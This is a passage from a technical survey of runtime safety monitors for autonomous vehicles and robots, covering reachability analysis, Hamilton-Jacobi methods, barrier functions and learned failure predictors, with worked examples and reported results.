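or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its highest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car can brake.

With both cars at 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the terms are

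7.5 + 0.25 + 25.6 − 14.1 = 19.3 m

For a parked lorry, the last term is zero and the distance is 33.4 m. This is 3.4 m more than in the earlier braking example, because the car may speed up before it responds.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough because once the front car is slower, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. The argument fails if the front vehicle brakes less hard than the rear one. Suppose a car at 15 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² behind a lorry at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², with no delay. The car stops after 22.5 m and the lorry after 25 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero, even though the gap shrinks by 4.2 m before their speeds are equal. Pek and Althoff use a second formula for such cases in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex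 Optimization*.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. Pek and Althoff object that other drivers may not follow the common-sense rules that RSS assumes, and that RSS lacks a formal specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses the second objection with formal models and safety proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. The first objection still stands and applies to every method that assumes other people drive legally.

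The result also depends on the chosen limits. If engineers assume that the front car can brake no harder than 5 m/s², the safe distance in the example falls from 19.3 m to 10.9 m. A car following at 11 m would then be unsafe behind a car that can brake harder than assumed.

### Checking plans against every legal movement

Keeping a safe following distance is not enough at a junction. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) compute all the space that each road user could occupy over time, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances. A plan is safe if the space the automated car could occupy never overlaps the space another road user could occupy at the same time. They tested the method on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

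Gruber and Althoff make the check faster by using several simple models of each road user. The simplest assumes only a maximum speed. If that maximum is 14 m/s, a car can move at most 14 m in one second, so the predicted area extends 14 m in every direction, plus room for the car's length and width. A second model also limits acceleration, and a third assumes that the car follows its lanes. Each model includes every movement the car can make and some it can't, so the car must be within the area where all the predictions overlap.

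The computer first compares the plan with the area predicted by the simplest model, and uses the next model only if the two overlap. It also reuses areas from the previous cycle, which are larger than necessary but still valid. For a left turn at a junction with three other vehicles, the check took 12 ms, about an eighth of the time the standard method needed. The check for a lane change on a motorway took 3 ms. Both checks covered the next 1.7 seconds.

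Longer predictions are much less precise. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² may be 2.5 m behind its expected position after one second, and 22.5 m behind after three. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentle emergency braking requires a longer prediction, since the prediction has to cover the whole manoeuvre. From 15 m/s, a car needs 3.75 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² but 7.5 seconds at 2 m/s². By then, the space that other cars could occupy may cover the whole road.

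Pek and Althoff avoid having to verify a long plan in full. Their method has five steps:

1. The car's usual planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes all the space they could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the path from which the car could still avoid all of that space.
4. From there, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, that ends in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely.
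5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new path as far as that point. If not, it keeps to the last path that passed, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and replaces a verified plan only with another verified plan. It therefore always has a safe plan, provided that its sensors detect everyone in view and other drivers obey the law.

Prediction and planning together took about 36 ms on average. In 127 test drives with a BMW, the car avoided every collision, although many of the obstacles were foam dummies or simulated vehicles. In one test, the usual planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side without accounting for a dummy car in the lane. The fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the BMW just in front of the dummy car. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*,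 also tested a planner that had no information about other road users, and the car still followed only safe paths in urban scenarios recorded in real traffic.

This independence from the planner is useful when the planner is a neural network. *SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based checks to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to reject decisions that would break traffic rules, and the full reachable sets to rule out collisions.

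Moller, Tungka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* that existing safeguards of this kind can detect a bad plan but cannot actively keep the car safe if the main planner fails. They have started to address this by running a small backup planner on an embedded automotive computer. Pek and Althoff's stored manoeuvre solves part of the problem because the car can still use it when no new plan arrives. However, the manoeuvre lasts only a few seconds and leaves the car stopped, perhaps in a lane with moving traffic.

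### Narrower limits and probabilities

Most drivers rarely brake as hard as their cars allow. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each driver's limits from observed accelerations. The method encloses these accelerations in an ellipse and uses it to compute the forward reachable set. If a new acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the method enlarges it.

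The difference can be large. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and its driver never brakes harder than 2 m/s², then after two seconds it can be at most 4 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. With full braking at 8 m/s², it could be 16 m behind. But the ellipse widens only after the driver does something new, and the first hard braking may cause a collision. Yang and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee requires the initial ellipse to include the hardest possible braking. Since their updates only enlarge the ellipse, the reachable set could then never be smaller than the worst-case one.

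Another option is to attach probabilities to the reachable sets. Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan developed a method for this in 2020, which Sankaranarayanan summarizes in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*. The monitor uses a vehicle's recent movement to infer how it is being controlled, then extrapolates its future movement. For example, suppose a drone's path suggests a 70% chance that it is flying straight, 20% that it is turning gently and 10% that it is turning sharply. If only the reachable set for the sharp turn touches a mast, the probability of hitting the mast is at most 10%.

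The researchers predicted drone positions four and six seconds ahead, using 45 minutes of flights over Colorado. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that the reachable sets come with a guarantee but the Bayesian estimate does not. If the real chance of a sharp turn is 30%, a bound of 10% is wrong even though every set is correct. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan later also inferred the vehicle's goal, such as reaching a place while avoiding a mountain. This improved accuracy over longer horizons but required a simpler model of how the vehicle moves.

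### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A following distance describes the edge of a backward reachable tube in one simple case. For more complicated motion, engineers usually have to compute the tube numerically, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard method.

The method starts with a function ℓ(x) that measures the signed distance from state x to the unsafe set. It is positive outside the set, zero at the edge and negative inside. The value function V(τ, x) is the lowest value ℓ reaches within the next τ seconds, starting from x, if the controller maximizes that value and the disturbance minimizes it. The tube consists of all states where V is zero or less.

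In the gap example, with no braking, ℓ is the gap. In the worst case the gap shrinks by one at every step, so the value after three steps is the current gap minus 3. That value is 1 at gap 4, which is safe, and 0 at gap 3.

When the state varies continuously, V obeys the equation

∂V/∂τ = min(0, maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)), with V(0, x) = ℓ(x)

Here u is the control, w is the disturbance, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The term ∇V · f is the rate at which the safety margin changes as the state moves. Looking further ahead lowers the margin at the rate the disturbance can force despite the best control. The minimum with zero stops the margin from rising again, because a later recovery does not undo a failure.

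Take a car that is a distance s from a parked lorry, travels at speed v and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Let ℓ = s. Under full braking, the margin after τ seconds is

V = s − vτ + 2.5τ²

We can check this against the equation. V changes by 1 per metre of distance and by −τ per m/s of speed. The distance changes at a rate of −v and the speed at −u, so the right-hand side is the maximum of −v + uτ. Full braking gives this maximum, −v + 5τ, which equals ∂V/∂τ. The rate reaches zero when the car stops, at τ = v/5, and the margin then stays at s − v²/10. At 15 m/s, the edge of the tube is 22.5 m from the lorry, which is the braking distance used earlier. If a wet road can reduce the braking by 1 m/s², the edge moves back to 28.1 m.

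Few systems have such a simple solution, so a computer usually solves the equation on a grid. It first sets V to ℓ in every cell. At each small time step, it estimates the slope of V from neighbouring cells, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, and updates V, keeping the lower of the old and new values. It continues until it reaches the horizon.

Weekly and Bayen note that computing the tube has typically taken minutes to hours, so engineers have done it in advance and looked up the result during operation. A stored tube is wrong if the wind changes or the road is wetter than expected. Their graphics-card solver is fast enough to recompute some tubes while a robot is moving. In the three-variable test problem, one vehicle tries to catch another. The variables are the two coordinates of their relative position and the difference in their headings.

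| Variables | Points per side | Cells | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms (112 per second) | 28.9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16.4 ms (61 per second) | 53.9 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | – |

With four variables, going from 31 to 51 points per side multiplies the number of cells by 7 and the time by almost 14. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so doubling the points per side means about 2⁵ = 32 times as much work. Adding a fifth variable with 51 points would make the computation take at least 51 times as long, or more than 11 seconds. Because the time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods above four variables, including neural networks that approximate the value function. Derajić has trained such networks for systems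 with up to 13 variables.

A tube computed on a grid also only approximates the true one. On the three-variable problem, the new solver and an established one disagreed on 4 of about 11,200 cells. On the four-variable problem, with both solvers at their default settings, the new solver's tube was more than 7% smaller. Most of the difference came from how the two programs smooth the solution and treat the edges of the grid. A tube that is too small is dangerous because it leaves out states from which failure may be unavoidable. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the tube's edge as uncertain. On a coarse grid, a designer would be wise to make that band at least one cell wide.

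### Barrier functions

Reachable sets show whether failure is possible. Barrier functions give an upper bound on its probability, without simulating any futures or storing a table of risks. A barrier function v assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions:

- v is never negative.
- v is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of v after the next step is no higher than its present value.

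The probability of ever failing is then at most the current value of v. For example, suppose a system starts in a state where v = 0.3. If more than 30% of runs failed, with v at least 1 at each failure, the average of v would rise above 0.3, which the third condition rules out.

For the gap example, try v(g) = cᵍ, where c is a number between 0 and 1. At gap 0 this equals 1, as required. The third condition is

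0.2cᵍ⁻¹ + 0.5cᵍ + 0.3cᵍ⁺¹ ≤ cᵍ

Dividing by cᵍ⁻¹ and collecting the terms gives

0.3c² − 0.5c + 0.2 ≤ 0

This holds for every c from 2/3 to 1. The bound is tightest at c = 2/3, so the probability of contact from gap g is at most (2/3)ᵍ. At gap 2 this is 0.444, which is also the exact probability when there is no time limit.

The risk over three steps is only 0.08, so the bound is far too high for a monitor with a short horizon. A barrier that depends on time gives a tighter bound. With k steps left, the barrier is v = cᵍmᵏ, where m = 0.2/c + 0.5 + 0.3c is the factor by which the average of cᵍ grows in one step. With c = 0.2, m is 1.56, and the bound for gap 2 over three steps is 0.2² × 1.56³ = 0.15. This is still nearly twice the true risk, but it takes one line of arithmetic. A barrier that matched the exact risk at every gap and step would contain the same values as the original table.

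This bound depends on the probabilities, unlike a reachable set. If the gap shrinks with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2, and stays the same with probability 0.45, the smallest valid c is 5/6 and the bound at gap 2 rises to 0.694. If shrinking is as likely as growing, the only valid c is 1 and the bound is 1 at every gap. That bound is useless but correct, because the vehicles will eventually touch.

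A continuous system has infinitely many states, so engineers can't check the barrier conditions one state at a time. Feng and colleagues use a computer to search for a polynomial barrier. The program tries to write the required inequalities as sums of squares, which are never negative. If it succeeds, the conditions hold at every state. The search takes 0.8 to 15 seconds on a laptop for their test systems, and engineers can run it before deployment.

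### Updating the bound with observations

Feng and colleagues extend barrier functions to include sensor readings that arrive during operation. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(failure | readings) = P(failure and readings) / P(readings)

They find an upper bound p for the numerator of this fraction and a lower bound q for the denominator. The risk is then at most p/q, so the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − p/q.

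Suppose the gap starts at 2, and one step later a sensor shows that it has not grown. The probability of this reading is q = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The gap is now 1 or 2, so the barrier function gives

p = 0.2 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.444 = 0.356

The probability of staying safe forever is at least 1 − 0.356/0.7 = 0.49, compared with a bound of 0.56 before the reading. If the sensor had shown a gap of 3 instead, the bound would have risen to 0.70.

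To compute p and q, the monitor starts from the latest reading and works back to the beginning. At each reading, it sets the value to zero for every state the reading rules out. The table shows results for five of the nine test systems, using Feng and colleagues' labels. The guaranteed probability is that of staying safe for some systems and of reaching a target safely for others.

| System | No readings | Two readings | Five readings | Time for five |
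|---|---|---|---|---|
| osc | 0.436 | 0.532 | 0.873 | 0.62 s |
| descent | 0.704 | 0.626 | 0.124 | 1.12 s |
| vanderpol-2 | 0.158 | 0.169 | 0.567 | 0.21 s |
| liederivative | 0.246 | 0.232 | 0.056 | 1.76 s |
| lotka | 0.504 | 0.708 | 0.963 | 5.62 s |

With two readings, every update took 0.05 seconds or less, but the time grows as readings accumulate. An update of 5.6 seconds is too slow for a car, though it might be acceptable for a chemical plant. The low bounds are also hard to interpret, because a guarantee of 0.124 may mean that the system is in serious danger or that the true probability is 0.99 and the bound is loose.

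When p is at least as large as q, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. One cause is that a polynomial barrier can rise above 1 even in safe states. If its average over the states that fit the readings is 1 or more, the bound is uninformative.

Uncertainty about the starting state can have the same effect, because the method takes the highest p and the lowest q over all possible starts. Suppose the readings have a probability of 0.5 from one start and 0.1 from another, and the risk given the readings is 20% from either start. The joint probabilities of failure and the readings are then 0.1 and 0.02. The method combines p = 0.1 from the first start with q = 0.1 from the second, so the guaranteed probability of safety is zero, although the true probability is 80% whichever start is correct.

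### Unnecessary stops

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they stop a system when there is little danger. A vehicle that braked whenever it could not certify the next three steps as safe would brake at gap 3, where 99.2% of runs are safe. Yang and colleagues add that in dense traffic, worst-case assumptions can leave a car with no acceptable plan.

Pek and Althoff measured how often their verifier would trigger a fail-safe manoeuvre on real roads. They recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic, and later checked the driver's actions with the verifier. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered a fail-safe manoeuvre. They examined each one and judged 47 justified and 54 unjustified.

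| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Failure of the numerical solver | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The unjustified interventions would have taken up roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is good evidence that worst-case checks need not stop a car from making progress, at least when each check requires only a fail-safe manoeuvre rather than a whole verified journey. But the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and merging into heavy traffic or turning across it would be a harder test.

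Most of the unjustified interventions happened because the prediction left out traffic rules, so engineers could avoid them by adding those rules. This would make the reachable sets smaller, but the guarantee could then fail if another driver broke one of the rules, for example by not giving way.

Set-based methods need no probabilities for other people's behaviour, but they cause some needless stops. In the gap example, the risk at gap 2 can range from 0.08 to 0.45, depending on how often the driver ahead brakes. Gap 4 remains certified for three steps however often that driver brakes, because the gap changes by at most one unit per step.

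This makes reachable sets well suited to checking that an emergency manoeuvre is still available. They are much less useful when a car has to choose between two plans and can certify neither as safe. One plan may have a 0.008 risk of failure and the other 0.362, and identifying the safer one requires estimating those probabilities.

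## Learning to predict failure from data

A solver may take seconds to decide whether a system can reach an unsafe state, but a neural network trained on the solver's answers can respond in milliseconds. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) reports timings for both on a model of three water tanks. The solver, dReal, took about 2.4 seconds for each starting state, while the network took 2.1 milliseconds, including a check on whether its answer was reliable.

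This speed depends on computation done before deployment. Labelling the 20,000 states in the tank data set takes about 13 hours, at 2.4 seconds per state, and training then takes about three minutes.

A stored table involves a similar exchange, but it needs an entry for every cell. Another of the models, an artificial pancreas, has six variables, the same number as the two cars whose grid had 10¹² cells, but its network has only about 300 adjustable numbers. Bortolussi and colleagues fitted these to about 14,000 labelled states and held out about 6,000 more. For states outside the training set, the network interpolates, with no guarantee that the result is correct.

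### What the labels mean

A network's output depends on the labels it was trained on. Bortolussi and colleagues label a state "unsafe" if any possible future reaches the unsafe set within the horizon. In the gap example, with a horizon of three steps, gaps 1, 2 and 3 would be labeled unsafe and gap 4 safe. A perfect classifier would therefore output 1 at gap 3, where the risk is only 0.008. An output of 0.7 would reflect uncertainty about the label, not a 70% chance of contact.

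To estimate a probability, engineers can label states with the outcomes of simulated runs. When a system behaves randomly, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, simulate several futures from each sampled state. Suppose y is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the network outputs p. A common training loss is the cross-entropy:

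loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

From gap 2, 8% of runs fail, so the average loss for a predicted risk p is −0.08 log p − 0.92 log(1 − p). This is about 0.33 for p = 0.02, 0.28 for p = 0.08 and 0.42 for p = 0.3. The minimum is at p = 0.08, the true risk. With enough runs and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss trains the network to output the probability of failure, even though every label is 0 or 1.

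### Classifiers trained on reachability labels

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to classify states as safe or unsafe for six simulated systems. The networks classified 99.25% to 99.98% of states correctly. The rate of false negatives, unsafe states classified as safe, was at most 0.33%. Further tuning, which included searching for misclassified states, reduced this rate to at most 0.15%.

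Bortolussi and colleagues added a rule for rejecting doubtful predictions and called the combination neural predictive monitoring. The rule uses two scores from conformal prediction, which compares the network's output for a new state with its outputs for labelled states kept out of training. The first score is high if the opposite label looks implausible, and the second is low if the labelled states offer little support for the predicted label. A second classifier, trained on earlier correct and incorrect predictions, uses these scores to accept or reject each new prediction.

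They tested each network on 10,000 states. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| System | Variables | Wrong predictions | Wrong predictions rejected | All predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 45 | 100% | 5.4% |
| Neuron | 2 | 21 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Three water tanks | 3 | 19 | 100% | 4.4% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 12 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Artificial pancreas | 6 | 36 | 100% | 5.0% |
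| Helicopter | 29 | 57 | 97% | 6.1% |

The rule catches almost every error, but most of the predictions it rejects are correct. For the pendulum, of the about 537 predictions it rejected, 45 were wrong. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a fail-safe mode or run the solver after a rejection. For the water tanks, running the solver would bring back the 2.4-second delay. At ten checks per second, a rule that rejects 5% of predictions would reject one every two seconds on average.

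To reduce rejections, they drew a large pool of new states, labelled only those that the rule rejected, and trained again. One round lowered the rejection rates to between 0.5% and 4.5% and raised the average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.82%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states helped much less.

These monitors need the exact state. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* instead uses a short sequence of noisy readings and compares two designs. The first is a single network that predicts the label directly from the readings. The second reconstructs the states and then classifies them, and its two parts are trained together in a final round. The second can learn from the true states, which are available in simulation but not during operation.

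Reconstructing the states usually helped. For a pendulum whose sensor measured only its energy, the rule rejected 27% of the direct predictions but only 10% of those from the two-part design. For a 28-variable helicopter model whose sensor measured only altitude, the two-part design was 99.84% accurate. But all the systems in this study were deterministic apart from sensor noise. Cairoli and colleagues describe combining hidden states with unknown choices as an open problem for these monitors. This combination was also difficult for exact methods.

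### Learning how much margin is left

A safe-or-unsafe label does not show how close a system is to the boundary. The value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does, because it gives the smallest safety margin the system will reach under the best control. If time moves in steps and there is no limit on the horizon, it satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = min(ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(x′))

Here ℓ(x) is the present margin and x′ is the state that follows control u. If disturbances matter, V(x′) is the value under the worst disturbance. Suppose that under the best control, a robot's distance from an obstacle is 8 m, 3 m, 1 m and then 4 m, where it stays. Working backwards, the values are 4, 1, 1 and 1. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good score later can make up for a bad one, but taking the minimum prevents this.

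A learning algorithm can improve its estimate of V by repeatedly replacing the left side of the equation with the right. However, the equation also has false solutions. If no margin is ever below −10, then V = −10 everywhere satisfies it, although this would mean that every state is doomed. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 removes these solutions:

V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min(ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(x′))

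Where the margin is 8 and γ is 0.99, an estimate of −10 now becomes 0.08 − 9.9 = −9.82. This is slightly higher, so repeated updates move the estimate away from the false solution.

Another method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the continuous Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It needs no labels, because the loss is the difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. The network N supplies only part of the answer:

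V(τ, x) = ℓ(x) + τ · N(τ, x)

When no time is left, τ is zero and V correctly equals the present margin. For the car approaching a parked lorry, the exact solution while the car is braking was s − vτ + 2.5τ², so the network only has to learn N = 2.5τ − v. Training starts with short horizons and gradually extends them.

### Errors near the boundary

High average accuracy is not enough for a monitor that triggers braking. Suppose a car approaches the lorry at 15 m/s from 100 m away. It must start braking at 22.5 m to stop in time, but a network puts the boundary at 20 m. If the test states are evenly spread over the 100 m, the network is right for 97.5% of them. But a car that waits for the network's warning hits the lorry at 5 m/s every time, because every approach passes through the 2.5 m where the network is wrong.

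Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, address this by choosing training states that are only just safe. They apply the method to a car on an oval track whose edges are 3 m from the centre line. They find states in which the car touches the edge while moving exactly parallel to it. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory, gives the control inputs that lead there, so they can calculate the car's path backwards in time. They then shift the states along this path sideways by up to 10 cm to produce examples on both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

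The table compares this method with sampling uniformly around the track edges.

| Network and training | Failure rate, uniform sampling | Failure rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 passes | 66% | 30% |
| Three layers, 30,000 passes | 50% | 45% |
| Three layers, 70,000 passes, 4.5 s horizon | 35% | 16% |
| Three layers, 70,000 passes, 6 s horizon | 47% | 36% |

The difference narrowed with more training, and the failure rate fell to 8%, which is still far too high for the learned function to count as a guarantee. Dallas and colleagues also compared the shapes of the predicted safe sets. They had no exact solution, so their reference was a larger network trained in the same way, and agreement with it could reflect shared errors.

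In tests on a real car, the calculation took about 3 milliseconds. The software corrected the driver's steering and slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the start of the bends. This required looking ahead, because a car on the straight may be 3 m from either edge and still be going too fast for the bend. Following the centre line around a bend of 12 m radius at 13.5 m/s takes a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

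### Adapting to new surroundings

A value function for one track is useless on another. For robots in unfamiliar places, Derajić trains networks that take the current observation or a set of detected obstacles and produce a safety function for that scene. The distance to the obstacles is easy to compute, so the network learns only how much to subtract from it to allow for the robot's motion:

V(x) = ℓ(x) − correction, where the correction is never negative

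This design rules out the most obvious errors but does not make the boundary exact. For the car at 15 m/s, the correct subtraction is 22.5 m, so a network that subtracts only 18 m wrongly marks the car as safe at 20 m. But even a network that subtracts nothing cannot mark a position inside the lorry as safe, because the margin there is negative before any subtraction.

Most of Derajić's networks learn from solutions computed on a grid, but one method replaces the grid with a search over extreme controls, such as full braking with the wheels turned fully left. This works because, for the robots considered, the best control at any moment is an extreme one. Two controls give four combinations of extremes, so a ten-step search has about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences. A graphics card can evaluate many of them at once.

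In simulations and in tests on ground and flying robots, the learned functions avoided collisions better than distance checks and hand-designed rules. The improvement was greatest with short planning horizons and moving obstacles.

### Forecasting a safety metric

Companies that assemble autonomous systems often buy components whose internal workings and training data they cannot inspect. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore predict a safety metric from the component's outputs. In one case study, a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line while it taxis. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the line, so the metric is its distance from the line minus 5 m, and a value of zero or more is a violation.

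The forecaster takes recent values of this metric, recent outputs of the component and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It produces a probability distribution for each future step, and the monitor uses the unfavourable tail. For example, if the forecast distance is normally distributed with a mean of 4.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the mean is within the limit but the 95th percentile is 5.02 m, so a monitor that uses this percentile gives a warning. The chance of a violation at that step is about 5.5%.

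Engineers can also train a network to output a percentile directly. Cairoli and colleagues use the pinball loss, which penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95th percentile, the penalty for forecasting a distance one metre too low is 0.95, which is 19 times the 0.05 penalty for forecasting it one metre too high.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models on the aircraft and on a self-driving car that has to keep to its lane. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting violations about to happen, with acceptable delay and memory use. Forecasting can also learn from safe runs, because the metric distinguishes a run that comes within 20 cm of the limit from one that stays on the centre line, which a pass-or-fail label does not. But the monitor has to measure the metric during operation, which for the aircraft requires knowing its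 position accurately.

### Predicting planner failure

A robot may also crash because its planner fails to find a new path in time. Mohammad, Higgins and Bezzo (2024), in *A GP-based Robust Motion Planning Framework for Agile Autonomous Robot Navigation*, predict this failure from two features. One is how soon the robot would reach the edge of its corridor of free space at its current velocity. The other is the number of sections in that corridor, which is higher for a more winding route.

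They collected successes and failures from a wheeled robot in ten simulated forests, grouped them by the two features and calculated the failure rate in each group. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value mainly from similar examples, then turns these rates into a smooth estimate. It also gives an uncertainty, but the monitor uses only the predicted value. With this prediction, the monitor doesn't need to run the planner's final stage, which takes more than 100 milliseconds for each future position.

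The monitor adds up the predicted failure probabilities along the robot's path. In the physical tests, the robot stopped and looked for a better starting point when the total exceeded 3. This total is the expected number of planning failures, not the probability of a collision. Thirty positions that each have a 10% chance of failure give the same total as three where failure is certain, although the second case may be much more urgent.

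Across 120 simulations, the monitor and recovery manoeuvre together improved the robot's success rate. They also prevented collisions in two physical set-ups, one with the wheeled robot and one with a four-legged robot, without any training on real data. The features probably made this transfer easier because they describe free space and the robot's motion rather than raw sensor readings.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

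Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed up to 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained for, but only 30–60% of the time on new ones. Its failure detector uses numbers from the model's last internal layer, which form similar patterns when different tasks fail.

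Each training run has a single label, success or failure, that applies to the whole run. One version of the detector adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score never decreases. The other uses a network with memory, trained with cross-entropy loss, and its score stays between 0 and 1. Either version runs in less than a millisecond.

The simulated tests used three models and two benchmarks, one with ten household tasks and the other with four tasks for each of two robots. Training excluded some tasks. In the physical tests, a robot arm performed 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, or 780 runs in total. The table shows the average results in simulation. The ranking score is the same as in the two-tank experiment, but applied to whole runs, so guessing gives 0.5.

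| Detector | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance from features of earlier runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LogpZO, a learned measure of unfamiliarity | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variation among ten sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The model's own output probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 |

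The last row and the row on successive plans leave out models that the method does not apply to. LogpZO was among the best methods in FAIL-Detect, an earlier comparison on single-task policies. It did less well here on new tasks, which *SAFE* attributes to overfitting.

Converting a ranking score into a detection rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, a ranking score of 0.78 would mean catching about 42% of failures with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The method uses the trained tasks to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms to a chosen rate, so the limit may not hold on new tasks.

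The ranking score also doesn't measure how early a warning comes, because it uses the detector's highest score from the whole run. A detector could do well even if it recognized a dropped object only after it hit the floor. To assess timing, the researchers compared when the alarms came with when a person judged that a run had failed. They found that the detector can give accurate warnings early in a run, potentially before the failure. In two of the physical examples, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

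Later detectors need less information. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses no failed runs. It measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data and whether successive plans agree where they overlap. The feature distance is useful when a robot keeps making the same mistake, because its plans may then agree perfectly. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the planned movements, so it could monitor a model whose internal features are unavailable. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) investigates whether the internal warning signals can be separated into features people can interpret, such as a missed grasp.

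For all these detectors, failure means not completing the task. A robot that stops short of a cup has failed without endangering anyone, and one that delivers the cup after hitting someone's arm may count as successful, so engineers who want a safety monitor need different labels.

### Too few failures

The less often a system fails, the harder it is to collect examples of its failures. If it fails in 0.1% of runs, 10,000 runs contain about 10 failures, and a network that always predicts success is 99.9% accurate.

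Suppose engineers use seven of the failures for training and three for testing. A detector that misses one failure in five still has a 51% chance of catching all three test failures. Rare causes may also be missing from the data. If one cause accounts for 5% of failures, there is a 61% chance that it appears in none of the 10,000 runs.

Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing tasks the robot often fails. *SAFE* left out the task of picking up a can of cola because the robot succeeded 98% of the time. Leaving out such tasks makes sense for comparing detectors, but a robot is much closer to ready for use on a task it completes 98% of the time than on one it completes 50% of the time.

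Adding extra failures to the training data helps a network recognize them but makes it overestimate the probability of failure. Suppose half the training runs failed, as in the physical tests above, but only 10% fail in use. The odds of failure fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so engineers have to divide the odds in each estimate by nine. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9:1, which become 1:1, or a probability of 50%. This correction assumes that successful and failed runs each look the same in use as they did in training.

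When failures are rare, false alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose a detector catches 42% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs. If 1% of runs fail, then 1,000 runs produce about four correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Labels that depend on the policy

Recorded outcomes depend on the policy in use at the time. Suppose a vehicle brakes on 90% of its visits to gap 1, and braking always prevents contact. If contact would follow within three steps on 36.2% of visits without braking, the logs will record it on only 3.6%. A network trained on these logs learns to predict the lower figure.

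This estimate is correct for a vehicle that keeps braking as often as before. Using it to justify braking less is dangerous, because the risk is low only when the vehicle brakes that often. Engineers can train only on the visits without braking, but that leaves a tenth of the data. Those visits may also be unusually safe if the driver braked whenever the situation looked worse than the gap alone suggested.

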